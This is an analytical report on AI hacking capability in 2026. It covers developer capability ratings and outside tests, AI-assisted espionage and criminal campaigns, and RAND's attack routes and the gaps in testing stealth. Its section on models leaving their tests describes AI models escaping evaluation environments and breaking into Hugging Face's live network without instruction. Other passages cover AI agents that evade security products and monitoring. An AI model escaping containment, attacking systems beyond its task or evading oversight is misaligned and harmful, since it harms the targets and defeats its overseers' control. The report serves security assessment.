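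After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. For the kernel, Astra took no more than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary account full control of the machine.

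Strictly speaking, the request to adapt the browser exploit was a human intervention, but a minor one. It contained no technical help and wouldn't have been necessary if the experts had supplied the official release at the start. The "many" requirement is harder to judge. Two products are not many, so the case also depends on other tests.

Sandbox Bench is a set of 22 challenges modelled on components of OpenAI's internal systems, almost all involving zero-days. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. Irregular's tests added zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let a person with no account read and change any data in a widely used database system. These results cover a good range of products. But Irregular also found that no attack succeeded on a fully hardened target, which counts against the rating, at least if "hardened" is read strictly.

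OpenAI's framework lists military and industrial systems among the targets a Critical model might let someone attack, but OpenAI has published no tests on them. Makers of such systems often keep their source code private, so an attacker may have only the machine code. Lacking source code seems to limit Astra much less than it limited earlier models. In SRE-Bench, a test of understanding programs without their source code, Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 tasks when it had four attempts at each, while Sol solved 68.7%. The programs were private, so Astra couldn't have memorised them. However, an attacker who understands a program must still find a flaw in it and exploit it.

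The public evidence supports the first condition fairly well for common software. It would be stronger if OpenAI said how many products its experts tried and how often Astra failed.

### Later ratings and AISI's support

Three more OpenAI models received the rating in November, starting with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity.

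The other two were GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Sol's rating suggests that this level of ability spread from OpenAI's most expensive model to a cheaper one in less than three months.

Constantin reports that AISI supports the ratings of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This complements OpenAI's evidence, because AISI's own test, Zero Energy, bears on the second condition. Both models were given only a goal and took control of the network, which fits "end-to-end" and "high level desired goal" well. The network is a more doubtful fit for "hardened targets", because it lacked a security team and fixes. AISI's agreement is still the best outside support for the rating, because AISI didn't have to rely on OpenAI's figures.

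### What OC5 requires beyond Critical

OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, while RAND's OC5 describes an operation by a whole organisation.

| | Critical | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A model with tools | About 1,000 people with any tools they choose |
| Target | Hardened systems in general | The particular target a state cares about most |
| Time and money | No limit stated | Years, and up to $1 billion |
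| Knowledge | Enough to find and exploit new flaws, or to plan a new kind of attack | Expertise years ahead of what is public |
| Staying hidden | Not in the definition | Usually essential |
| Other methods | None required | Human sources, physical operations and intercepted communications |

Being able to break into many hardened systems is different from being able to break into a particular one. A model that could break into 60 of 100 hardened systems would meet any reasonable reading of "many", but it would be no use to a spy agency whose target was among the other 40. An OC5 operation may take the agency three years and require a bribed technician, but it gets into the one system the agency wants.

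Stealth is the other large gap. In Irregular's short tasks, Astra's average success rate was 100% for both finding and exploiting flaws and for simulated network attacks, but only 52% for evasion. These tasks are a limited test, but they suggest that Astra was weakest at staying hidden, which a long spying operation depends on.

OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 come closer to OC5. They include "resilience and adaptation to hardened security defenses" and "sustained end-to-end operations". These are illustrations, so a model can reach Tier 3 without doing all of them. No public test has yet shown Astra keeping its access for weeks while a security team tries to remove it.

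The Critical threshold goes further than OC5 in one respect, because it rules out human help, while an OC5 team can use as much human labour as it likes.

### How much weight to give the ratings

The most obvious problem is that developers assess their own models. OpenAI wrote the definition, picked the products for the expert tests and ran those tests. It hasn't named the products, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to break into. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject that advice, although a board committee oversees them. Bot Mutiny makes a similar complaint about GPT-6 Cyber, for which every figure came from OpenAI's own tests.

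Outside organisations have done some checking. Mozilla judged the severity of the Firefox flaws, and AISI and Irregular ran their own tests. Irregular was working with OpenAI, but OpenAI published Irregular's unfavourable finding about fully hardened targets, which it would probably have left out if it only wanted to impress people. OpenAI says it withholds the product names because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason until users have installed the fixes. Naming the products then would let their makers confirm or dispute the account.

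Companies sometimes give a model a high rating out of caution, without believing that it has the ability. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". The Astra system card, for example, calls the model's High rating for biology precautionary. The August statement about hacking was also precautionary. In September, however, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold and described exploits that met at least part of the definition. The September decision is therefore much stronger evidence than the August statement.

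The "Critical" rating may serve as advertising, since a company that sells security tools benefits if customers think its model is frighteningly capable. But it also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and to warn customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

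OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of a separate incident, not because of the rating. Its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that didn't involve Astra. But the extra safeguards still give developers a reason to rate models too low, even if they also have an incentive to exaggerate. That incentive is not enough to dismiss the rating, particularly now that AISI has supported it.

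Developers can also change their definitions. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, defined Critical in almost the same words as the 2025 version, so the company didn't lower that threshold to fit Astra. But it did rewrite the definition of High. The 2023 version required a model to develop exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or to carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy. The 2025 version refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and puts more emphasis on scale, so a model rated High under one version might not have been rated High under the other.

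A developer can loosen a definition by summarizing it informally, without publishing a new version of it. When OpenAI announced its decision, it said Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is weaker than the definition's "without human intervention", because a person could intervene several times without guiding each step. The announcement also quoted the full definition, so readers could see the difference.

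Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. There is good reason to, since four models have now reached Critical, the top level for hacking, and the current scale can't distinguish between them. A new level above Critical could require a model to stay hidden from a security team, or to break into a system that the testers chose beforehand. If OpenAI instead makes Critical harder to reach, a future model could be better at hacking than Astra and still receive a lower rating.

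## What do reports of real attacks show?

Reports of real attacks describe what people have done with AI against systems whose owners wanted to keep them out. These targets are more realistic than the ones testers choose when they rate a model's danger or score its abilities. But attackers prefer the easiest way in, so a group that used an old flaw might have been able to find a new one. A crude attack is therefore only weak evidence that the group's AI lacked skill.

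### Who sees which attacks

Most of this evidence comes from AI developers, security companies and government agencies. A developer can read what its customers ask a model to do, but may never learn whether the break-in worked. A security company can examine its clients' computers and the commands an intruder ran on them, but it often has to guess from the speed or style of those commands whether AI produced them. An agency such as the NCSC hears about incidents across a country, provided the victims notice and report them.

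Google has an unusually wide view of real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of the company's Gemini models, breaches that its Mandiant unit investigates for clients, and its own research. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that Google said in September it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. But *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the US government, mentions suspected Chinese hackers who had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. The two companies may mean different things by "autonomous", or Google may not have seen that campaign.

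The largest gap in these reports is attacks that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. If a spy runs one on private hardware and doesn't trigger the victim's security software, the developer never receives the prompts and the victim has nothing to report. Some attackers already run their own copies of models. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a China-linked group that attacked US medical facilities and ran its own copy of a model on hijacked cloud computers.

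Much of what investigators know about this autumn's attacks also comes from servers that the attackers carelessly left open to the internet. These servers hold tools, logs and sometimes the AI's transcripts, so they show the AI's share of the work much better than a victim's computer does. But the best state agencies seldom make that mistake. RAND's experts thought the public never hears of most top-level attacks. If there were five such attacks, and each had, say, a 10% chance of becoming public within a year, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did. The lack of a known state-grade attack by AI is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

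### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the AI mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved through networks and analysed what it found.

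Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group got into only a few of its targets. Some of the passwords in Claude's results didn't work, so people had to check them.

Security researchers criticised the evidence. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other companies could have used to look for the same intruders and confirm the account. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a person who picks the target and approves each break-in makes the most important decisions while doing little of the work.

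Unlike outsiders, Anthropic had the group's prompts, so its account of what Claude did deserves more trust than its account of what happened to the victims. Some of the targets were probably well defended, but nobody can check without their names. The tools Anthropic described were mostly standard and open-source, which suggests the group relied on known weaknesses rather than zero-days.

### Exploits made from patches

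Google's September report described a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and some prepared instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. It took less than six hours. The AI managed the scanning, fixed problems and kept changing the network addresses it used. The campaign searched for any systems that had left their credentials exposed, so it provides little evidence about AI's ability to break into well-defended ones.

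The November report describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the difference often reveals the flaw. The system made these comparisons continuously for popular web software, using several language models, some of which the attackers ran themselves. It then wrote an exploit and used it on real websites without waiting for a person's approval.

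Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites. The code contained comments in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a government.

Otto describes the operation as the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. He quotes Google making the narrower claim that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A person still had to set up the system and give it access to the models. The server also held scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, but that doesn't show that AI carried out the later stages of an intrusion alone.

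These vulnerabilities were n-days, and nothing suggests that the French sites were hardened. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may gain more from n-days than from zero-days, because a patch limits how much material the model has to search.

Installing fixes once a week used to keep careful owners fairly safe from n-days, but it may now be too slow. In late August attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management servers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits of their own. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits was under way, and it hit hundreds of organisations. Many AI-written exploits are still poor, however. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days,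 but most didn't work.

### Vapor Panda

The largest reported campaign by a state-backed group became public on 29 October. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), from the US security company CrowdStrike, describes a China-linked group that used Artex, a free set of AI agents designed for authorised security testing. The group ran Artex with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model. In 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 US organisations in fields such as defence, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

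It is unclear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike told Kapko (2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*) that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave it "moderate confidence" of a break-in. But *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had confirmed what intruders did after getting in at only nine organisations. Both figures could be right if most of the evidence shows that intruders got in but not what they did next, though the figure of nine is firmer.

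The reported damage was still serious. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no confirmation from a victim or government in CrowdStrike's account or the press coverage.

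The AI entered most of the commands. Human intruders tracked by CrowdStrike typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that a human operator directed a hierarchy of agents that shared what they learned and changed route when something blocked them. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens (words or pieces of words).

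Foreign ministries expect foreign spies, so some of these targets may have been well defended. But the agents deliberately avoided computers running software that watches for intruders, so the campaign is little evidence of whether they could have beaten it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. On RAND's scale, AI was replacing an agency's staff much more than its expertise.

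Other attackers have used similar tools. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes how an unidentified group used Artex against South Korean financial institutions and took data. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers Trend Micro's examination of three attackers' servers. One attacker had divided almost the whole job among 44 agents and probed at least 19 organisations. In another case, an experienced person did the hacking and used AI only to help write tools. The researchers concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

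### Models that left their tests

Some of the break-ins happened without an attacker, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Martin reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases are better evidence that the testers contained the models poorly than that the models are skilled.

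The Hugging Face incident in July is the main exception. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, the model found new flaws by itself, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. The developer also has a full record of what the model did in this kind of incident, so the AI's share of the work is much less doubtful than in attacks by criminals.

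This is the only main case that involves both new flaws and a real company's network. It is less clear whether the network was well defended or whether the new flaws were in it. Booz Allen Hamilton mentions the flaws together with the model's escape from OpenAI's test environment, so the model may have needed them mainly for the escape.

### Has an attacker used an AI-built zero-day?

The closest known case is from May, when Google Threat Intelligence Group found a zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale. It bypassed two-factor login, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model, though probably not Gemini, to help find the flaw and build the exploit.

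Part of Google's evidence was the style of the code, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to help with the code. The flaw was a logic error in which the developers had written an exception into the login check that defeated its purpose. Google argues that models are good at noticing such contradictions.

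The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so it would have been one step in a longer attack. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and may have stopped the campaign before it began. No public report appears to confirm that an attacker has broken into a system with a zero-day that AI both found and exploited.

Attackers are using more zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may explain some of the increase, but one month is a small sample, and investigators who recover an exploit usually can't tell how it was made. An attacker can delete the textbook comments in seconds. Firm proof of AI use would probably have to come from a developer's records of the prompts or from another badly secured server.

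### The rise since September

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) gave the first official report of a general increase in AI-assisted attacks. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving Artex and similar tools. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold inside a network.

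The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good ordinary security could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It said AI made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. It also said the tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions might not be. If current tools are easy to detect, the agency probably sees a reasonable proportion of the attacks that use them, but its finding is weak evidence about quieter attacks.

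The NCSC gave no numbers, but CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of the month left. The two organisations have different sources, so their agreement makes a real increase more likely. Some of the recorded increase may still come from analysts learning in October to recognise Artex's traces. Not every alarming attack can be counted towards the rise, either. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, notes that no clear evidence connected AI with the hackers who tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery stores in early November.

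### From capability to use

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but on 22 September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said the rise in attacks it had seen began in September. Attacks may therefore have been increasing for several weeks before the reports showed it. Individual cases have taken from days to months to become public.

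| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002's use of Claude | Detected in mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Two months |
| Six-hour credential theft | April to June 2026 | September 2026 | Two to five months |
| Vapor Panda's campaign | From 17 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 12 days |
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | From September 2026 | 24 November 2026 | Two to three months |

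The dates for the credential theft come from CyberInsider, which places it in the second quarter. The four lags cover only detected attacks.

The rise began about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the delay between a capability and its wide use is longer than that, because attacks on familiar weaknesses don't need a model that good. GTG-1002 had already run much of a similar campaign with Claude in September 2025, a year before the rise. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group was still describing attackers' gains from AI as gains in productivity.

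Waiting for open-weight models probably took up a large part of that year. Attackers who use Claude or Gemini risk losing their accounts, and the NCSC found that the recent attacks relied on cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found in tests that through most of 2025, open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released six to ten months earlier. So a free equivalent of the September 2025 Claude model would have appeared between March and July 2026. Attackers would then have needed another two to six months to adopt it and the tools built around it. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that attackers spent more of the delay waiting for the model than adopting it.

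The gap has since narrowed. The institute estimated it at four to seven months for two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks and measured a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later open model. The estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap has stopped shrinking.

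Open models can already threaten some owners who install every update immediately. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the corrected version reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn those published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. This was a test, not an attack, but for someone waiting for the update, such a flaw is hardly different from a zero-day. The record number of fixes therefore also gives attackers more material for building exploits.

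GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability should appear between January and April 2027. It might come later, because that gap is measured across many benchmarks and may be wider for the hardest tasks, such as taking over Zero Energy. Reports of attackers using it against real networks would take at least a few more weeks, and much longer if the attackers were quiet.

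## Which parts of a state campaign stay unseen?

The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 were mostly quick. Vapor Panda, for example, targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A top agency that wants one particular secret may spend years trying to get it, and much of the work involves no exploits. Outsiders can't learn much about that work from tests of AI hacking.

### The parts of a campaign

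Suppose an agency wants the design of a new missile from a foreign defence company. To choose its target, the agency has to find out which computers hold the design, who has access to them, and who supplies or repairs them. It also has to decide whether the design is worth the methods and contacts it will lose if the company detects the intrusion.

Agencies may already have some of the access a campaign needs, because they prepare it before they know what they will use it for. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of "implants", both physical and digital. An operation that starts today may therefore use access gained several years ago.

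The agency could also recruit an employee. RAND thinks this is easier and less risky than most people assume, because the recruiter can pretend to be anyone. An engineer who would never help a foreign government might help someone posing as a campaigner for openness, or do paid work for someone posing as a business partner. Or the agency can train someone and have them apply for a job at the company. That is slow and expensive, but many employers want similar people, so one trained candidate may be useful against several targets.

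A state can also tamper with something the company buys. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines' encryption. For decades, this helped them read messages they intercepted from dozens of countries.

The missile design may be on an air-gapped network, which is meant to have no outside connection. The attacker then needs something, usually a USB stick, to carry a program in and the data out. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 families of malicious software that crossed air gaps over 15 years. ESET suspected states in every case. Even so, one expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside happened about 300 times a year on such networks.

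Once inside, the agency has to stay hidden, perhaps for months, until it has found the design, and then get the data out without anyone noticing.

### RAND's 38 attack routes

RAND lists 38 routes that could help an attacker steal an AI model's weights. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day |
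| Using someone's credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Putting a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Imitating a model by querying it many times |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Crossing an air gap |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
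| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment the target uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

By a rough count, only eight of the 38 routes depend mainly on software flaws: the four in the first row, two of the attacks on access control and two of the AI-specific ones. The 18 routes in the last four rows depend mainly on people, premises, suppliers, hardware or intercepted signals. The other 12 include stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which models also exploit on cyber ranges.

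These numbers don't measure importance, since an armed break-in and finding a zero-day each count as one route, though armed break-ins are far rarer. The categories also overlap, because an attacker can use a software flaw to open a digital lock or break into a supplier. The total depends on what the attacker wants, and RAND's later study of research secrets lists 44 routes. Neither number covers a whole campaign. The 38 routes, for example, leave out some stages of an attack and the skill of combining routes.

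RAND's experts mostly agreed about how feasible the digital routes were, but disagreed much more about interception, physical access, suppliers and human sources. So it is hard to say how much an attacker would lose by being good only at software.

### Stuxnet, SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The plant's control systems had no connection to outside networks. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the attackers first attacked five vendors and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device.

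Stuxnet used at least four zero-days. A current model might find and exploit flaws like these within days, but that was only part of the operation. Stuxnet also had to change the speed of centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, so its makers had to understand the machines as well as the software. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range, is weak evidence that it could break real machines while hiding the damage from their operators.

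The SolarWinds operation stood out mainly for its stealth. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and hid a backdoor in its official updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update, so following the usual advice to update promptly made them vulnerable. The attackers then broke further into only a small fraction of these networks. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and CISA among the organisations affected. The security company FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first infected updates went out.

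Nine months is more than 400 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. To have an even chance of staying undetected that long, an intruder must keep its risk of detection to about one in 400 per day. Short tests can't measure such a low risk. If a model went unnoticed in 12 one-day tests, the true risk could still be as high as 22% per day, at 95% confidence.

The third operation, against XZ Utils, required patience. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent its volunteer maintainer useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have been fake, pressed the maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have let whoever controlled it into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found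 it within weeks because remote logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. Many experts suspect a state, but nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

The main hacking benchmarks don't test whether an AI can spend two years earning a stranger's trust, but this may not be especially hard for AI. Much of Jia Tan's work consisted of fixing code and answering messages, which current models do well. One agency could use AI to run dozens of such contributors at once.

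### Evidence on stealth and insiders

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks. They were early to conclude that tests often overlooked evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access over time).

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model attempted 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. It succeeded 40% of the time on tasks that involved hiding its activity or identity, but only 6.25% of the time on exploiting flaws. In Irregular's short tasks for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, evasion was the model's weakest area. The two sets of tasks differed, so the scores don't measure progress on evasion, but they suggest that the models' weak point has shifted from exploits to stealth. Gemini could enter only 30 commands per challenge,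 so its results provide almost no information about persistence.

Evading security software seems to be the easier part of stealth. *BypassGym* (Yuan, 2026) tested whether five small AI models could write programs that ran without being stopped by six commercial security products. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, succeeded in 17 of 18 runs. But Bitdefender's product let through only five of the 15 programs tested against it. The models received feedback about what the products had detected. A victim wouldn't provide that, but an attacker could get it by practising on a private copy of the product. The test ended once the program had run, so it didn't show whether a person reading the logs later would have noticed anything.

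Defenders who respond during an attack make a larger difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Depending on the network, the attackers achieved 41–100% of their goals without defenders and 0–55% with them. On a military intelligence network, the attackers took control of all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a company network, the defender slowed the attack to a third of its speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

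Detection alone wasn't enough to stop the attacker. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

These results are from April 2026 and may be weak evidence about attackers as good as Astra. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the smaller defending model. The defenders fixed weaknesses during the attack as well as watching for intruders, so some of their success came from hardening the network, which a careful owner would have done beforehand.

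The lack of human defenders remains the larger gap. After Mythos Preview's test in April, the AI Security Institute pointed out that its ranges didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute planned to add people or systems that respond to incidents in real time. Zero Energy still had no security team.

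The evidence on insiders comes mostly from real attacks. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, cites Microsoft's finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. It also describes North Korean workers who get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to alter their photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and help them do three or four jobs at once.

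This is an AI-assisted version of the planted candidate on RAND's list. However, humans still run the scheme. A defence company that interviews applicants in person and checks their backgrounds would also be much harder to fool. Getting someone to click a link is far easier than persuading an engineer to betray an employer for months.

In the table below, "untested" means that none of the main public hacking tests, from ExploitGym to Zero Energy, cover that part of a campaign. Smaller studies may cover it.

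| Part of the campaign | Closest public signal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Attackers use AI to research targets, but testers normally choose them | Partly tested |
| Preparing access over years | None | Untested |
| Recruiting or planting insiders | Phishing results and North Korean job applicants | Partly tested |
| Tampering with suppliers | Tests of breaking into software, but not of hiding changes in a product | Partly tested |
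| Tampering with hardware | None | Untested |
| Intercepting communications | None | Untested |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | ExploitGym, ExploitBench and OpenAI's expert tests | Tested |
| Moving through a network | The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Tested |
| Crossing an air gap | None | Untested |
| Evading defenders | Yuan's security products and the AI defenders of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Partly tested |
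| Staying undetected for months | None | Untested |
| Removing data | Real thefts, but no test with terabytes and a monitored connection | Partly tested |

### Are the untested parts the bottleneck?

If the unseen parts of a campaign are what limit it, public results overstate the danger. Suppose software work accounts for 30% of the cost of a campaign. Even if AI made that work free, the campaign would still cost 70% as much as before. And if the plan requires a mechanic inside the plant, the agency can't carry it out without one, however many exploits it has.

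In a related argument, CSIS says fears of autonomous AI attacks with zero-days are misplaced for now, because AI mainly makes familiar methods faster and cheaper. Each link in an exploit chain also gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions used no malicious software, so a shortage of exploits can't have held most attackers back. But the best state operations are probably underrepresented among detected intrusions. CSIS also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" before this autumn's campaigns, which make that description look dated.

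The opposing argument is that cheap, plentiful exploits let an attacker skip the slow parts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders have relied on tailored attacks being too expensive to carry out in large numbers. AI agents can attack thousands of targets and make a profit even if only a few attacks succeed. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the danger comes from long-tolerated flaws that attackers can now find and exploit "at a scale that was once unimaginable", not from new kinds of attack.

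Being able to attack many targets helps a criminal, who may not care which companies he breaks into, more than an agency that needs one particular company. But the agency can try many ways into that company. If the company has 50 suppliers and the agency has a 5% chance of breaking into each, independently of the others, it has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. It would still have to get from the supplier into the company, but it might not need to bribe anyone.

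RAND says that protecting a system from an attacker with two zero-days "looks very different" from protecting it from one with 50. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop the first attacker, but the second can break the monitoring software too. The second attacker can also keep going after a few of its exploits are detected. It might not need to hide for months if it can break in, take a small file and leave within a day.

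Real attacks provide some support for this. CSIS describes how one skilled person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. That person directed every stage but apparently worked without the large team such a campaign might once have needed. Martin also mentions reports that attackers used Artex against the European Commission. Neither case shows that the victims were well defended, and the NCSC found only familiar weaknesses behind the recent attacks it had seen.

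The cheap-exploits argument is therefore stronger for ordinary companies and government offices, whose important systems are connected to the internet. The bottleneck argument is stronger for a target like the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft, which combine three protections that few organisations have together: an air gap, strict limits on outgoing data and careful vetting of staff. Each would still obstruct an attacker with unlimited exploits.

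The effect of AI also depends on what the attacker already has. A criminal gang that acquires a model as good as Astra still has no trained agents, front companies or intercepted communications. North Korea already places workers inside foreign companies and can wait years for results. CSIS cites CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced attackers, including North Korea, are likely to gain the most from AI. If such a state has mainly lacked zero-days and people who can exploit them, AI could supply what it lacks, even if it never learns to recruit spies or cross air gaps.

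## Do exploit prices give early warning?

Exploit prices could reveal an AI capability that its owners want to keep secret, but most published prices are advertisements, and a price can fall for reasons unrelated to attackers getting better. A state that can't build its own zero-day exploits can buy them. If AI made good exploits easy to produce, the people who trade them would probably notice before outsiders did, and prices might fall before anyone published a test result.

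### How the market works

The seller is usually a researcher or a small company that has found a zero-day and built an exploit for it. An exploit broker buys the exploit and resells it, mostly to governments. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) reports that two former brokers put the usual commission at about 15–17%.

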